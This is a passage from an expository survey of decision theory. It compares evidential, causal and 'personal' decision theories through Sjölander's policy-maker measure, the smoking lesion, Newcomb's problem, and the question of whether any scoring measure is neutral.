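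Isaacs and Levinstein use the case to turn the argument from riches against EDT. The captors torture half of those who would pay and half of those who wouldn't, and the payers also lose money. Everyone can see this in advance, so by Ahmed and Price's reasoning, EDT recommends the option that does worse.

An evidentialist can object that her critics count prisoners when they should count occasions on which a prisoner sees red. Among 1,000 prisoners who pay, there are on average 1,090 such occasions, and on 945 of them the prisoner will be tortured. Among 1,000 who don't pay, there are 1,000 occasions, and on 900 of them the prisoner will be tortured. The proportion is therefore lower for payers, at about 87% rather than 90%. But this defence is uncomfortable, because the evidentialist is now the one saying that her critics have chosen the wrong group. Payers also lower the proportion only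 by producing extra red lights. Isaacs and Levinstein compare them to a migraine sufferer who pays for random false warnings so that each warning will be less worrying. EDT would not recommend buying those warnings, since they don't change the risk of a migraine, but it would be good news to learn that one had bought them in the past. Similarly, all John gets for his dollar is evidence that he paid before.

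### Imposing a theory on a population

The comparisons so far are between people who already follow a theory or choose an act. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) instead asks what would happen if someone made a whole population follow a theory. He imagines a policy-maker who can influence how people decide, for example through education, and wants to maximize average utility.

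He models the population with structural equations. Each equation determines one variable from its direct causes and an error term, which stands for everything else that affects it. An agent is one complete set of values for the error terms, and the equations then settle everything about her. In his version of the smoking lesion, a person's decision theory is itself a variable:

| Variable | Direct causes in the model |
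|---|---|
| Lesion | None |
| Decision theory, D | None |
| Beliefs about the population | Decision theory |
| Smoking, A | Decision theory, beliefs, lesion |
| Cancer | Lesion, smoking |
| Utility, U | Smoking, cancer |

An agent's counterfactual utility, U(a), is her utility when the equation for A is replaced with a fixed act a, much as with the do-operator. E is an average over the population. A follower of EDT chooses the act she believes has the highest E(U | A = a), and a follower of CDT chooses the act she believes has the highest E(U(a)).

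Sjölander argues that neither quantity can measure success, because both compare acts instead of theories and a fair comparison needs one measure for all theories. He proposes E(U(d)), the average utility if the policy-maker set everyone's decision theory to d.

He then assumes that each agent has correct beliefs about the quantity her theory tells her to maximise, and that the theory affects her utility only through the act it leads her to choose. On these assumptions, he proves that CDT does at least as well as any theory that gives everyone the same advice, as EDT does. This follows because imposing such a theory has the same effect as imposing the act it recommends, and CDT recommends the act that is best to impose.

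With the earlier numbers for the smoking lesion, EDT values smoking at −64 and abstaining at −26, so if the policy-maker imposes EDT, everyone abstains. Half of them have the lesion, and the average utility is −50. If she imposes CDT, everyone smokes and the average is −40.

This result counts mainly against naive EDT. Sjölander's follower of EDT uses a correlation from the population before the policy. But Sjölander points out that if everyone followed EDT or CDT, the lesion would have no influence on who smokes. A follower of EDT who knew about the policy could therefore stop treating smoking as evidence of the lesion, and smoke.

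Sjölander also proposes a third theory, personal decision theory, in which an agent maximises her own expected counterfactual utility rather than the population's average. Suppose that smoking would give 60 percent of people a utility of 1 and the rest 0, and that abstaining would do the reverse. Everyone smokes under CDT as he defines it, so the average utility is 0.6. Under personal decision theory, each person chooses the option that gives her a utility of 1, so the average is 1. He proves that, given his two assumptions, no theory does better than personal decision theory.

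Much of this advantage comes from the first assumption, under which followers of personal decision theory know exactly what each act would do for them, while followers of CDT know only averages. Lewis's formula uses the agent's own credences, so someone with the same knowledge would choose the same act under CDT. Sjölander suspects that some authors already understood CDT this way, but he found no clear statement of it. He adds that distinguishing causal from evidential utility has little point for a single agent who knows all this, since an act gives her the same utility whether she chooses it or it is imposed from outside.

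### Newcomb's problem under the policy-maker's measure

In Newcomb's problem, the assumption that a theory affects utility only through the act can fail. A predictor who examines a person's brain may detect which theory she follows, and her theory then affects how much money is in the box as well as how many boxes she takes. Let x be the smaller prize and z the larger. If the policy-maker imposes theory d, the average winnings are:

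E(U(d)) = x · P(two-boxing) + z · [1 − P(forecast of two-boxing)]

Followers of CDT and of personal decision theory take both boxes, and followers of EDT take one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be how much more likely a forecast of two-boxing is under imposed CDT than under imposed EDT. Then:

E(U(CDT)) − E(U(EDT)) = x − zΔ

CDT's followers therefore do better only if Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. If the predictor goes by age, sex and education, teaching people a new theory won't change its forecasts, so Δ is zero and CDT's followers get $1,000 more. If the predictor identifies followers of each theory with 99 percent accuracy, Δ is 0.98 and EDT's followers get $979,000 more on average. Sjölander also considers theories that recommend randomising, and shows that followers of one of these can do better than followers of either CDT or EDT when the forecast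 changes gradually with how often people take both boxes.

### Whether any measure is neutral

The predictor's past accuracy doesn't reveal Δ. Suppose half a population follows EDT and half follows CDT, and the predictor has been right about 99 percent of each half. The theories can then score as follows:

| Measure | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Average winnings of people who already follow the theory | $990,000 | $11,000 |
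| Average if the policy-maker imposes it and the forecasts stay the same | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Average if she imposes it and the predictor detects it 99 percent of the time | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The top row conditions on a person's theory, giving E(U | D = d), while the other rows intervene on it, giving E(U(d)). The dispute over whether to condition or intervene on acts therefore also arises over how to score the theories.

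Sjölander's measure suits the policy-maker, and both camps could advise her to use it, because she would be intervening on other people and her decision is normally evidence only about its effects. But a player already in front of the boxes must decide which to take now, which is a different question. If the predictor can detect theories, followers of CDT can agree that they would be richer if someone had taught them EDT before the forecast, and still take both boxes. If the predictor relies only on education, followers of EDT can agree that the policy-maker should impose CDT, and still treat their own choices as evidence about what is in their boxes.

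A fair test must also give followers of both theories the same problem. Wells devised a case in which evidentialists are certain to finish with less money than causalists. Isaacs and Levinstein object that the two agents start with different credences about what they will do, so they don't face the same problem.

The 20-cent fee comes closest to a neutral test because refusing both of the seller's offers leaves the buyer with what he had, whatever the boxes contain. We can therefore tell that paying the fee is worse without using probabilities. John, by contrast, is $1 poorer for paying only if we compare the two acts while holding the coin fixed, just as a one-boxer is $1,000 poorer only if we hold the contents of the box fixed. Evidentialists object to this kind of comparison.

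Even the 20-cent fee doesn't quite isolate CDT's mistake, because on Monday the buyer can't make himself refuse the boxes on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a follower of EDT who expected to switch to CDT overnight would also pay the fee. So the mistake must lie in Tuesday's purchase, which has an expected loss of 25 cents by EDT's calculation and an expected gain of at least 50 cents by CDT's.
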